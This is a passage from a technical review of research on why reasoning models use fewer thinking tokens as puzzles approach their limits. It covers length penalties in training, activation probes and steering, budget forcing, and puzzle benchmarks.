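| 60,000 | 30,600 | 40% | 41,100 | 50% |
| 90,000 | 9,500 | 10% | 43,700 | 38% |

In this model, a length penalty makes the best length fall as problems approach failure only if the penalty also applies to wrong answers. When it applies to all answers, the best length peaks at a success rate of 63% and falls well before success reaches zero. If only right answers are penalized, the best length keeps rising as the success rate drops and levels off near 50,000 tokens. With no length penalty, the best choice is always to use the whole budget.

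The predicted peak comes too early, though. If the penalty worked as it does in this model, token use should start to fall while the reasoning models were still solving more than half of the puzzles. Instead, o3-mini's token use on the Tents puzzles peaked near the largest size it could solve, and Shojaee and colleagues also found peaks close to the accuracy collapse.

The mismatch may come from assuming that the solver chooses a length in advance and uses all of it. Suppose instead that it can detect a solution and stops there. After any number of failed tokens, its chance of success with further tokens is the same as at the start, so continuing is worthwhile whenever starting was. The best policy is then to continue until solved on every problem with *d* below 100,000 and not to start on harder ones. Average length would rise steadily with *d* up to that threshold, where both length and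 accuracy would drop to zero.

This is closer to the experimental results, except that the drop is too sudden. A real model can only estimate a problem's difficulty. Near the threshold, it might stop immediately on some attempts and write a great deal on others, and the average would fall gradually as early stops became more common. That would fit the scatter Shin noticed in Apple's results, where some failed runs used very few tokens and others used enormous numbers. The fit is only rough, because training doesn't find the best policy and token counts in failed runs rarely fell to near zero.

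### Models trained with penalties

Lee and colleagues tested what happens when all answers pay. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open reasoning model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems with the reward

correctness − 0.3 × length / maximum length

After 1,200 training steps, accuracy and length had both dropped sharply:

| Test set | Accuracy before | Tokens before | Accuracy after | Tokens after |
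|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8% | 5,553 | 68.0% | 561 |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4% | 7,958 | 40.2% | 965 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3% | 9,579 | 32.5% | 1,222 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 13,298 | 0.0% | 1,810 |

The penalty on failures taught the model to stop too early. At step 400, it still scored 86.8% on MATH-500 using 3,279 tokens, so most of the harm came later in training. Responses shrank by a similar proportion on all four test sets, between 86% and 90%, and the model still wrote the most on AIME, the hardest set, where it solved nothing. These are averages over whole test sets, so responses could still be shorter on the hardest problems within each.

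Lee and colleagues blame the collapse on penalising the length of wrong answers, but their evidence is mixed. The formula they print for a series of weaker penalties would reward longer wrong answers, contrary to their text. Their version of *GRPO-LEAD* (2025), which gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, also collapsed. So did one of two runs that penalised length only in right answers, ending at 59.6% accuracy and 591 tokens on MATH-500. They also argue that scores in an all-wrong group grow without limit as the lengths become similar, but for a group of two responses their formula always gives +1 and −1.

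Their alternative, ACOER, applies the length penalty only to correct answers and eases it when accuracy drops. It cut the average MATH-500 response to 2,134 tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. Before this training, the model wrote three times as much on the hardest level of problems as on the easiest. Afterwards it wrote 6.6 times as much, because responses to easy problems shrank more. To explain why models spend fewer tokens as problems approach failure, the penalty would have to shorten responses to hard problems more instead.

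Xiang and colleagues found the same tendency when they compared several small models trained to write less. For each model, they divided the number of tokens used on the hardest 30% of problems by the number used on the easiest 30%. The ratio was 2.4 for DeepScaleR, the model they started from, and 5.4 after training with ALP. It was 4.6 for a model that another group trained with a fixed length penalty on right answers. The increase is probably overstated, because the researchers limited responses to 4,096 tokens. DeepScaleR averaged 3,906 on AIME problems, so the limit must have cut many of its longest responses short.

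One model in the comparison, L1-Max, was trained to stay within a maximum length stated in the prompt. It did use fewer tokens on the hardest problems than on middling ones in some of the test sets. This is perhaps the best direct evidence that training for length control can produce such a drop, but it comes from a single model with an unusual kind of training, and Xiang and colleagues didn't test why it happened.

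Training can also leave a model with unused budget when the reward doesn't penalise failed responses for their length. Liu and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model with responses cut off at 4,000 tokens. In one version, the average response settled at about 2,000 tokens. They suggest that the model had adapted too closely to easy problems, which it could solve briefly and which made up a growing share of the useful training signal. When they discarded problems whose sampled responses were all right or all wrong, length fell at first and then rose towards the limit. Their full training method cut response length by over 70% without losing accuracy.

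The habit of stopping early might then carry over from easy problems to ones the model never solves. A habit spread this way in a small experiment with Qwen3-4B. Researchers trained the model on mathematics with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers, then asked it to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one mistake.

Before this training, the model checked the text word by word and gave the right count 94% of the time. Afterwards it was right 84% of the time, and in half of the failures it had gone paragraph by paragraph and found no mistakes. It chose this method at the start of the trace, and returned to checking every word when the prompt asked for a step-by-step approach. The drop in accuracy is only a little over two standard errors, and the comparison doesn't separate the penalty from the rest of the training. But the behaviour resembles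 what Chan saw in Claude on large Hanoi puzzles, where the model avoided a long procedure it could have at least attempted.

A coding test in the same experiment shows that such shortcuts can be selective. The most heavily penalised version of the model often left out the rest of a file after the part it had to change. Its performance recovered when the researchers rearranged the files so that a later part also needed a change, which shows it had been skipping the work of copying unchanged code rather than the essential edits.

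Whether a shorter trace hurts accuracy depends on the problem. Nohara and colleagues (ICML 2026) trained three small models with length penalties of different strengths and found that accuracy was often highest at a medium length. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response. Trained without a penalty, it used over 12,000 tokens and reached only 19.5%. On AIME 2025, the hardest of their mathematics tests, the same model's accuracy rose with length across the whole range, from 13.3% to 21.5%. A penalty that removes useless text on one set of problems may therefore cut reasoning that the model needs on a harder set.

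*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found that shorter responses were more likely to be right early in training, but that this advantage weakened as training with the length penalty continued. It concludes that length penalties can gradually move a model from cutting redundant text to thinking too little.

### Training on problems the model never solves

Fatemi and colleagues ran a more direct test, with no length penalty. They took a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output and trained it further on four olympiad problems that it had failed in all of many attempts. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method in which a second network predicts the reward. Each failure received a reward of −0.5, and the model's responses got longer.

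They attribute this to PPO averaging the blame for a failure over all the tokens in the response. With their settings, a reward of −0.5 produces about 10 units of total blame if the second network predicts a reward of zero. Each token gets about 0.01 units in a response of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.001 in one of 10,000. Training therefore penalizes a longer failure less, even though the extra tokens did nothing to solve the problem.

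When Fatemi and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on four olympiad problems it couldn't solve, its outputs instead shrank quickly to fewer than 80 tokens. The rewards were all the same, so only the KL term provided a training signal. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that short responses incur a smaller KL penalty because they have fewer tokens in which to drift. The figure shows the minimum response length, so it is less clear how far the average fell.

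Both results come from training only on a handful of problems the model couldn't solve, which no developer would do in practice. They still show that training on constant failure doesn't push a model toward any particular length. The effect on length depends on details of the training method unrelated to whether the developer wanted shorter answers. This matters for R1, whose traces got shorter on Apple's puzzles even though its published reward has no length penalty.

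GRPO could also produce a peak in response length without a length penalty. Fatemi and colleagues prove that a negative score makes the model less likely to end its response where it did, which encourages longer responses. Wrong answers get negative scores only when another attempt at the same problem succeeds. GRPO would therefore lengthen failed attempts on problems the model sometimes solves, but not on those it never solves. In three of four cases, Su, Healey and colleagues found the longest responses on questions the model sometimes solved. But connecting that result with training is speculative, and the effect would more easily explain why traces stop growing than why they shrink.

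### What developers have said about length control

OpenAI has not published the reward it used to train o3-mini, the model with the steepest fall. The model's effort settings show that OpenAI could influence how long it thought, but they don't show whether training penalised length or whether any penalty applied to wrong answers. Anthropic has not published the reward for Claude 3.7 Sonnet either, so we can't check whether a lighter penalty explains its milder fall.

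DeepSeek has said much more about R1, whose only known length control is a limit on response length during training. Such a limit can discourage very long attempts when shorter ones succeed, but it does not reward a 5,000-token failure more than a 20,000-token one.

The remaining model in Apple's token curves, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, learned by imitating R1's responses. DeepSeek didn't train it with reinforcement learning, so no length reward acted on it directly. Its tendency to use fewer thinking tokens as problems approach failure may come from R1's responses or from the Qwen model that DeepSeek started with.

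Kimi k1.5 would be a better test case, because Moonshot's report gives the exact penalty on long wrong answers, but neither the Apple study nor the Tents study included that model. Of the models known to show the drop in thinking tokens on those puzzles, none has a published training recipe that includes a length penalty.

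## Whether models set their thinking length in advance, and what happens when they must continue

Outsiders can't trace early stopping back to a published reward, but they can look inside open models. As a model reads a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. If a model predicts that it will fail to solve a puzzle before it starts thinking, the activations at the end of the prompt might reflect that prediction. They might also indicate how long the trace will be.

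### Predicting trace length before the first token

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the second possibility on MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They recorded a model's activations at the marker that opens the thinking, before the model had written anything. They then fitted a probe, a simple formula that predicts something from activations:

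predicted thinking tokens = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the *h*s are the activations in one layer. The researchers fitted the weights *w* and the constant *b* on 90% of the problems, with a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from memorising those problems. On the other 10%, predicted and actual lengths had a correlation above 0.8 in models of several sizes, and later layers gave better predictions. The correlation was 0.84 for one model, so the predictions account for about 70% of the variation in length between problems.

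That alone doesn't show that the model plans its length. Harder problems get longer traces, so a probe that only picked up difficulty would also predict length well. Sheng and colleagues therefore tried to change the length. They took the average activations on each of the four harder levels and subtracted the average on the easiest. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost exactly the same direction, and the harder the level, the longer the vector. They averaged the four into one vector, *r*, and added a multiple of it to the model's activations as it worked, a technique known as steering:

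h′ = h + λr

A negative λ shortened the models' thinking and generally made them less accurate, while their final answers stayed about the same length. Their thinking grew longer when λ was positive. The vector strongly affected the probability of the end-of-thinking marker and had much less effect on randomly chosen tokens.

So something in the activations that tracks difficulty also affects when the model stops thinking. Sheng and colleagues conclude that models plan their length in advance, which is a stronger claim than the steering result supports. Suppose a model has a 1 in 5,000 chance of ending its thinking at each token. Its traces will average 5,000 tokens, and if steering halves that chance, they will average 10,000, even though the model never set a length in advance.

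Thinking length varied widely among the failed runs in Apple's results, which also limits how much an advance decision could explain. Activations before the first thinking token depend only on the prompt, so a probe reading them would have predicted the same length every time Shojaee and colleagues ran one model on the same puzzle. An early judgement could have affected how likely a short run was, but the differences between those runs arose after the model started writing.

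The probe and steering experiments also don't cover problems hard enough for traces to shorten. They used competition problems from MATH, AIME and OlympiadBench, and even the smallest model solved 28% of the AIME problems. Researchers could fit a probe on small puzzles and test it on puzzles past the size where traces are longest. If its predictions fell along with the actual lengths, the shortening would probably start with how the model reads the puzzle. If they kept rising, the shortening would more likely come from what happens during the thinking.

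### Do activations show the chance of success?

A model that gives up sensibly needs some estimate of its own chances, which isn't the same as knowing that a problem is hard. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, separated the two with about 4,000 problems from an American school mathematics competition, each with a difficulty score based on how real students did. They fitted one probe to predict that score and another to predict how often the model itself would succeed. These are the correlations for GPT-OSS-20B at its three effort settings:

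| Effort | Difficulty for students | Model's own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Medium | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| High | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Some of this information is in the question's wording. A formula using only the problem's words scored 0.74 at predicting student difficulty and between 0.25 and 0.42 at predicting the model's success. Predictions from the activations scored higher in every case, so before it starts thinking, the model has some information about whether it will succeed.

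The decline at higher effort is harder to interpret. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning makes the signal less accessible. But a model that thinks longer also solves more problems, which leaves fewer failures to predict. They also estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from only five attempts per problem, which is too few to distinguish a 90% chance of success from a 99% chance, so the target gets noisier as the model improves.

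Their results on length go against a simple version of the recognition explanation. GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that students found hard, and more when the probe predicted a lower chance of success. If a low expected chance of success makes models stop early, that relationship has to reverse on harder problems. It could, but the study didn't include a range of difficulty where accuracy has collapsed and traces get shorter.

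GPT-OSS-20B would be a good model for testing this. Before Igbinedion and colleagues retrained it, its outputs often described even the 7-disk Hanoi puzzle as too long, and anyone can read its activations. Researchers could measure whether the probe's predicted chance of success drops at the sizes where the model starts to decline, and whether steering the activations to raise that prediction makes the model continue. If the prediction drops but steering has no effect, that would mean the information is present in the model but doesn't determine when it stops.

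### How much of a trace comes after the last change of answer

A trace can also continue long after the model has in effect finished. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut traces off after every sentence, added the end-of-thinking marker, and made the model answer at once. This gave them a series of answers for each trace, from the model's answer with no thinking to its final answer.

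Averaged over all tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions, and wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. The rate varied widely by task. The model almost never changed its answer when choosing a software tool, but did so at least once on about four out of five mathematics problems. On three harder sets, including AIME 2026 and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, about 32% to 67% of thinking tokens came after the last change of answer.

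This is a problem for using trace length as a measure of effort. Suppose one trace has 20,000 tokens, 60% of them after the last change of answer, and another has 12,000, with a third after it. The second is 40% shorter, but the model reached its final answer after 8,000 tokens in both. A fall in thinking tokens of that size could therefore come entirely from less checking.

Tokens after the last change aren't necessarily wasted. A check that confirms an answer looks useless afterwards, but it might have found an error. Datta and colleagues found that a probe could choose a stopping point that saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. On mathematics, saving 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by roughly 4%, so at least some of the later text helped.

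The method would be especially useful for testing whether models stop because they wrongly believe they have finished. If they do, then on puzzles beyond the peak the answer should settle early and the model should check it only briefly. If the model is instead giving up, its forced answers should still be changing when it stops. The method needs an answer short enough to ask for after every sentence, which rules out large Hanoi puzzles, but a researcher could ask for a single square of a Tents grid.

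### User reports of recurring token counts in Codex

Thinking length may sometimes depend on something outside the model's reasoning. In mid-2026, vguptaa45, a user of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, posted *GPT-5.5 Codex reasoning-token clustering* on the tool's public issue page. The post reported that GPT-5.5 responses used exactly 516 thinking tokens far more often than one would expect, with further spikes around 1,034 and 1,552, each 518 tokens after the last. A model that stopped because of what it had just written would be unlikely to land on the same counts repeatedly, so a fixed limit or a quirk in how the system counts tokens seems more likely.

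The blog post *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* relays another user's report of running one hard problem ten times. Four runs stopped at exactly 516 tokens and gave wrong answers, while the other six used 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and were right. The post also relays a claim that adding "THIS IS HARD" to the prompt made the model think for longer. It calls the pattern truncation, but acknowledges that OpenAI had not given a cause. OpenAI's closest statement, the September 2025 *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, is about an earlier model, GPT-5-Codex, and says only that the model adjusts its thinking effort to the complexity of the task.

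If the reports are right, they matter most for models with hidden traces. Someone who sees only a token count and a wrong answer can't tell whether the model stopped on its own or the system cut it off. Nothing suggests that the system cut o3-mini off in the Apple study. This would be easy to check, because runs that ended at a fixed limit would cluster at the same few lengths regardless of puzzle size.

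### Making a model continue

Whether stopping early hurts a model's performance depends on what it would have done with more tokens, which researchers usually test with budget forcing. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how to use it to shorten or lengthen a trace. To shorten a trace, the software inserts the marker that ends the thinking once the trace reaches a set length. To lengthen one, it adds the word "Wait" and lets the model continue. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) shortens traces by giving every token except the end marker a score of minus infinity, which forces the model to produce the marker.

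Early work with "Wait" reported better accuracy, but later results are mostly discouraging. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) extended the thinking of three small models trained on R1's output. Accuracy rose with length at first, then declined on all three of their mathematics tests. In one comparison, it rose from 82.2% at 385 tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at nearly 16,000. The early rise partly reflects the inclusion of points below normal length, which the researchers got by cutting runs short.

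*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) tested one of the same models on AIME 2024. Repeatedly forcing it to continue lengthened the average trace from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000, and accuracy fell steadily. The paper attributes this to the nudge making a model that already checks its own work doubt itself and abandon useful partial results. In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), forcing made little difference to a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and could make a 70-billion-parameter one perform worse.

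Accuracy may also decline in longer traces when the model isn't forced to continue. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) compared forced traces with long traces that a 32-billion-parameter R1 model produced without forcing. Accuracy was about 54% for both kinds at 6,000 to 8,000 tokens, and 47% to 48% at 12,000 to 16,000. However, an unforced model writes more on harder problems, so difficulty, rather than length, could explain the decline in the unforced traces.

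Steering gave better results. When Sheng and colleagues lengthened the thinking moderately, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose in all five models:

| Model | Normal | Steered to think longer |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.3% | 29.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.4% | 55.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 61.3% | 67.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.8% | 67.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 65.4% | 66.7% |

These gains are modest. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and the percentages are consistent with eight attempts at each, so the largest gain would be 14 more right answers out of 240. Stronger steering gave no further gains and sometimes made results worse. Still, the contrast with "Wait" suggests that the method used to lengthen a trace matters. Steering makes the model less inclined to stop, whereas adding "Wait" makes a model that has just finished continue and implies that something is wrong.

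### Why these results don't carry over past the peak

All these experiments used problems that the models solve fairly often, which affects what forcing can do. Let *p* be the accuracy before forcing, *g* the share of wrong answers that more thinking corrects, and *l* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − p)g − pl

If a model starts at 87% accuracy, and more thinking corrects 20% of its wrong answers but spoils 5% of its right ones, its accuracy drops by about 1.8 percentage points, even though a wrong answer is four times as likely to be corrected as a right one is to be spoiled. Beyond the accuracy collapse, the model has almost no right answers to spoil, so forcing it to continue could only help or leave accuracy about the same.

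The best thinking length also grows with difficulty, at least on problems a model can solve. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, accuracy on MATH problems peaked at about 1,000 tokens on the easiest level and 7,500 on the hardest. The decline past these peaks on school mathematics is not evidence that more thinking is useless on large puzzles.

A gain beyond the peak wouldn't necessarily mean better reasoning, either. Ghosal and colleagues argue that longer thinking mainly makes a model's answers more varied. In their simplified mathematical model, answers are points on a line, and the expected reward is

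exp(−d²/2v) / √(2πv)

where *d* is the distance between the model's average answer and the best one, and *v* combines the spread of its answers with the width of the region that earns a reward. The expression is largest when *v* = *d*². A model whose usual answer is far from the right one can therefore improve by scattering its guesses more widely, until it scatters them too much.

The natural control for forcing a model to continue is to spend the same number of tokens on separate attempts. When Ghosal and colleagues did this and took the most common answer, accuracy was up to 22% higher than with one extended trace. But separate attempts didn't help on Apple's hardest puzzles. Luck is also unlikely to explain success on a large Checker Jumping puzzle, because more varied guessing would almost never produce 120 correct moves in a row. If forcing models to continue did solve such puzzles,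 the extra thinking would have to be helping to solve them.

Such a gain would mean that the model had stopped too early on a task it could solve, which counts against the idea that it had correctly judged the task infeasible. The model might have learned to give up, whether or not a length penalty taught it to, or it might have wrongly believed it had finished and found its error on a second look. The text after the forced continuation could help distinguish these explanations, because a model that had given up should resume unfinished work, while one that thought it had finished should start by checking its answer.

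Finding no gain would be less informative, because the model might be unable to solve the puzzle at any length, or "Wait" might be a poor way to get useful work out of it. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by using the same method on slightly smaller puzzles that the model solves perhaps a third of the time. If forcing the model to continue helped there but not on the larger puzzles beyond the peak, then extra tokens would help little on the larger ones, whatever made the model stop.

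The experiment would also need more than Apple's 25 runs per size. If forcing raised the success rate from zero to 5%, 25 runs would still contain no success 28% of the time, whereas 100 runs would almost always contain at least one. Apple's move checker finds the first wrong move, so it could also be used to measure whether a model gets further through a puzzle without solving it.

Two earlier results come close to this test but suggest different answers. The o3-mini model solved larger Tents grids at high effort than at lower settings, so longer thinking can help near the limit of what a model can do. After Igbinedion and colleagues retrained GPT-OSS-20B, it wrote much longer Hanoi attempts but still failed nearly every time on 7 disks, so stopping early had made little difference to its success on that puzzle.

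## Puzzles on which traces keep growing as accuracy falls

Several larger studies have found that reasoning models write more on harder problems even when they solve almost none of them. These results are evidence against a general fall in thinking tokens, but some of the tests stop too early to detect a fall, and in one study token counts fall on individual puzzles but not in the averages.

### How much thinking a harder problem needs

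Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, propose a rule for how long a model should think. They define a problem's complexity, κ, as the smallest number of elementary steps that solves it. Their compute law says that an ideal reasoning model would use

thinking tokens ≈ α × κ

where α depends on the model and how it picks tokens. A second law says that accuracy should shrink as exp(−λκ), which follows if small independent errors build up with every step, as they may in long Tower of Hanoi answers. An ideal model in this sense would keep thinking for longer as its accuracy approached zero. The law ignores cost, so it can't tell us whether such persistence is worthwhile.

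The law is about steps, and a bigger puzzle doesn't always need more of them. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) work out how many tokens certain problems require, using a simplified model of a language model called a bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO). Wherever the text is cut, only a fixed-size summary and a fixed number of earlier tokens that the model looks back at can cross the cut to help produce the next token. In this theory, a problem is easy if one such step can solve it however long the input is.

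Checking whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones is easy, because one bit is enough to summarize the digits read so far. An efficient model would need no more thinking tokens for 1,000 digits than for ten. A flat token curve on such a problem would be a sign that the problem is easy, not that the model has cut its reasoning short.

Deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros is hard because the summary would have to hold a count that outgrows any fixed size. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that the tokens needed grow at least in proportion to the string's length. They construct two inputs with different answers that the model can't tell apart at any step if its trace is too short, so it writes the same trace and answer for both and gets one wrong. They prove similar bounds for finding numbers in a list that add up in a certain way and for deciding whether a network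 has a route between two points. In their experiments, GPT-5.2's token use grew roughly linearly on all three problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens. Accuracy dropped substantially when the token budget was too small.

Some hard problems also have token needs that don't depend on the size of the input. Following a chain of references through a table, for example, takes more thinking when the chain is longer, but not when the table has more unused rows. A flat or falling curve is therefore evidence of too little thinking only if the horizontal axis measures how much work the problem requires. The bounds also apply only to traces that reliably reach the right answer, so they don't establish how long a failing model should continue.

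### Thirty variants of one question

To test the compute law, Zhang and colleagues wrote 40 questions, ten each in mathematics, science, language and code, and made 30 variants of each. Variant n applies an operation n times. In one language question, the model moves through a grid of letters. The current letter determines the next move, and part of the grid shifts after each step. The researchers removed questions whose answers repeated in a pattern that a model could guess.

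Ten open models attempted each variant eight times, with at most 20,480 tokens per attempt. The table shows the rank correlation between the variant number and the average number of thinking tokens. The correlation is 1 if the average rises with each harder variant and −1 if it falls with each one.

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Language | Code | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.86 | 0.91 | −0.35 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
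| Thinkless-1.5B (length control) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| AdaptThink-7B (length control) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
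| Sky-T1-32B | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The clear exception is the smallest DeepSeek model, which tended to think less on the harder language questions. Its weak result on code is partly an artefact, because on some code questions, including a variant with only one step, it left its thinking section empty and did the work in its answer instead.

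Thinkless and AdaptThink were trained with reinforcement learning to save tokens, but their traces still grew with difficulty, and AdaptThink had the highest overall correlation between trace length and difficulty of any model. So training a model to think less doesn't necessarily make it think less on the hardest problems.

However, a rank correlation can stay high even when token use falls late. If token use rises steadily up to variant 27 and then drops over the last three variants to about the level of variant 24, the correlation is still 0.99. If the drop covers the last five variants and returns to the level of variant 20, it is 0.96. The correlations also don't show how close accuracy came to zero, and averaging 40 questions blurs any peaks that occur at different variants. So the test shows that traces generally grow with the number of steps, but it is poor at detecting a fall that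 begins only near failure.

A second test by Zhang and colleagues did find traces that were much too short. They joined pairs of unrelated mathematics problems and compared the thinking tokens used on each pair with the total used on the two problems separately. The two figures differed by an average of 32% to 53% of that total, depending on the model. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B used 2,177 tokens on a counting problem and 3,547 on a polynomial problem, and got both right every time. Given both together, it used only 732 tokens and was right on a quarter of its attempts.

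The pair was clearly feasible, and the model had plenty of tokens left. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on correct traces, chosen so that the trace for each pair was about as long as the traces for its parts combined. The fine-tuned model used 4,300 tokens on the same pair and was right 87.5% of the time. Its correlation on code questions rose from 0.15 to 0.91. At least in this small model, stopping early reduced accuracy, and training on some well-chosen examples largely fixed the problem.

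### Falls hidden in the average of 21 puzzles

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), whose Tents results came up earlier, tested four models on 21 puzzles from Simon Tatham's collection. Each puzzle had four levels of difficulty and five instances per level. Each cell below gives accuracy and average tokens, including the answer:

| Model | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
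| GPT-5 | 83.8%, 4,154 | 69.5%, 10,180 | 58.1%, 17,274 | 5.7%, 19,862 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.5%, 10,257 | 44.8%, 19,033 | 21.0%, 23,104 | 0%, 23,609 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1%, 7,695 | 53.3%, 20,633 | 44.8%, 27,038 | 0%, 36,787 |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1%, 10,602 | 56.2%, 29,714 | 41.0%, 43,751 | 1.0%, 61,307 |

Average tokens keep rising in all four models as accuracy collapses, which looks like the opposite of the Apple result, but each level's average combines 21 puzzles that become too hard for the models at different points. In the paper's appendix, which lists the puzzles separately, GPT-5 used fewer tokens at the hard level than at the normal level on 10 of the 21. Qwen3 did so on 11, and DeepSeek and Kimi on four each.

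On Galaxies, which asks the player to divide a grid into symmetrical regions, GPT-5 shows much the same pattern as o3-mini on Tents:

| Galaxies grid | Solved by GPT-5 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 5 of 5 | 8,991 |
| 5 by 5 | 2 of 5 | 21,186 |
| 7 by 7 | 0 of 5 | 17,833 |
| 15 by 15 | 0 of 5 | 5,402 |

The falls are concentrated on puzzles that the model had already stopped solving. The next table splits the puzzles by whether the model solved any of the normal instances, and counts how many then had a lower average at the hard level:

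| Model | Fell, if it solved none at normal | Fell, if it solved some at normal | Falls of more than 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 14 | 9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9 of 13 | 2 of 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 13 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 | 4 of 9 | 0 of 12 | 0 |

Across the four models, token use fell in 23 of 37 cases where the model was already failing, but in only 6 of 47 where it wasn't. This fits with token use starting to fall near or after the accuracy collapse. Nearly all the steep falls were in GPT-5. The steepest fall in the Apple study was in o3-mini, which is also an OpenAI model.

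GPT-5 doesn't always stop early when it fails. Between the normal and hard levels, its average rose from 13,840 tokens to 40,030 on Keen, an arithmetic puzzle, but fell from 14,494 to 3,365 on Magnets. It solved all five normal instances of each puzzle and none of the hard ones, so something about the puzzle must affect whether the model keeps reasoning. Board size may play a part. GPT-5's token use fell on ten puzzles, and Magnets is the only one of them whose hard board has fewer than 100 squares. But the model was already failing many of the large-board puzzles before the hard level, so these results can't separate the effect of board size from that of earlier failure.

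These counts are rough because each average covers only about five runs. A single run that breaks off at the start lowers an average of 20,000 tokens to 16,000. In a separate analysis of Tents traces, Berdoz and colleagues excluded failed runs of under about 1,000 tokens with no usable reasoning, which they attributed to infrastructure faults. Any such runs left in the benchmark averages would exaggerate the falls. Some failures also have causes other than difficulty. All four models failed every easy instance of Solo, a form of Sudoku, but three of them solved at least four of the five normal ones, so the easy version or its prompt may have been faulty.

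Token caps could also hide falls in token use. Five of Kimi's averages on hard puzzles are exactly 65,536 tokens, a power of two, so all its runs on those puzzles probably hit a cap, and we can't tell how long they would have continued. Large gaps between difficulty levels could hide falls too. On Tents, the grids jump from 8 by 8 to 15 by 15, skipping the 10 by 10 grids where o3-mini's token use peaked. A model's token use could peak between those two sizes and then fall, but still be higher at 15 by 15 than at 8 by 8.

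### What the longer traces contained

Berdoz and colleagues also examined whether longer traces contain more useful reasoning. They had language models list the claims in each open model's Tents traces, such as "this square holds a tent", and link each claim to the earlier ones it followed from. They then calculated

η = (log V − H) / (log V − log S)

Here *V* is the number of claims in the trace and *S* is the number needed to state the solution. *H* is the entropy of the flow that results when every claim that doesn't depend on another starts with equal weight and that weight moves along the links between claims. It rises as the weight spreads over more claims. An η near 1 means the reasoning is focused on the solution.

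In 85 solved traces, η had almost no correlation with token count (−0.05). The amount of checking relative to the reasoning behind the solution did grow with token count (correlation 0.53). Some of the growth on harder puzzles may therefore be extra checking, and a shorter trace isn't necessarily less focused.

Failed traces had 52% more claims than correct ones on grids of the same size, and their first error came about half as far into the chain of reasoning. So on these grids, failing models mostly made mistakes early and then searched widely. The comparison covers only ten failed traces, on grids of up to 7 by 7 that the models could often solve, so it provides little evidence about grids far beyond their ability.

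### The check for early abandonment in CogniLoad

Kaiser and colleagues looked for early quitting more directly. Their benchmark, CogniLoad, describes several people and then gives 20 to 250 statements that change the clothes, music or other attributes of everyone who meets certain conditions. The model has to say how one person ends up. The researchers counted the work in each puzzle as the number of conditions to check plus the changes that affect that person. In all 25 models, tokens per unit of work tended to be lower on larger puzzles. They measured this with

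κ = average tokens / (average work × average tokens per unit of work)

This κ has nothing to do with the κ in the compute law. It equals 1 if tokens per unit of work don't depend on the size of the puzzle, and it ranged from 0.24 to 0.60 in the 25 models. A low value might mean that models quit large puzzles early, but it has more innocent explanations too. Suppose half the puzzles take 100 units of work and half take 900:

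| Tokens on small puzzles | Tokens on large puzzles | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 10,800 | 1.00 |
| 4,000 | 8,000 | 0.49 |
| 6,000 | 6,000 | 0.36 |
| 8,000 | 4,000 | 0.28 |

Traces get shorter only in the last row, but κ is well below 1 in the two rows above it as well.

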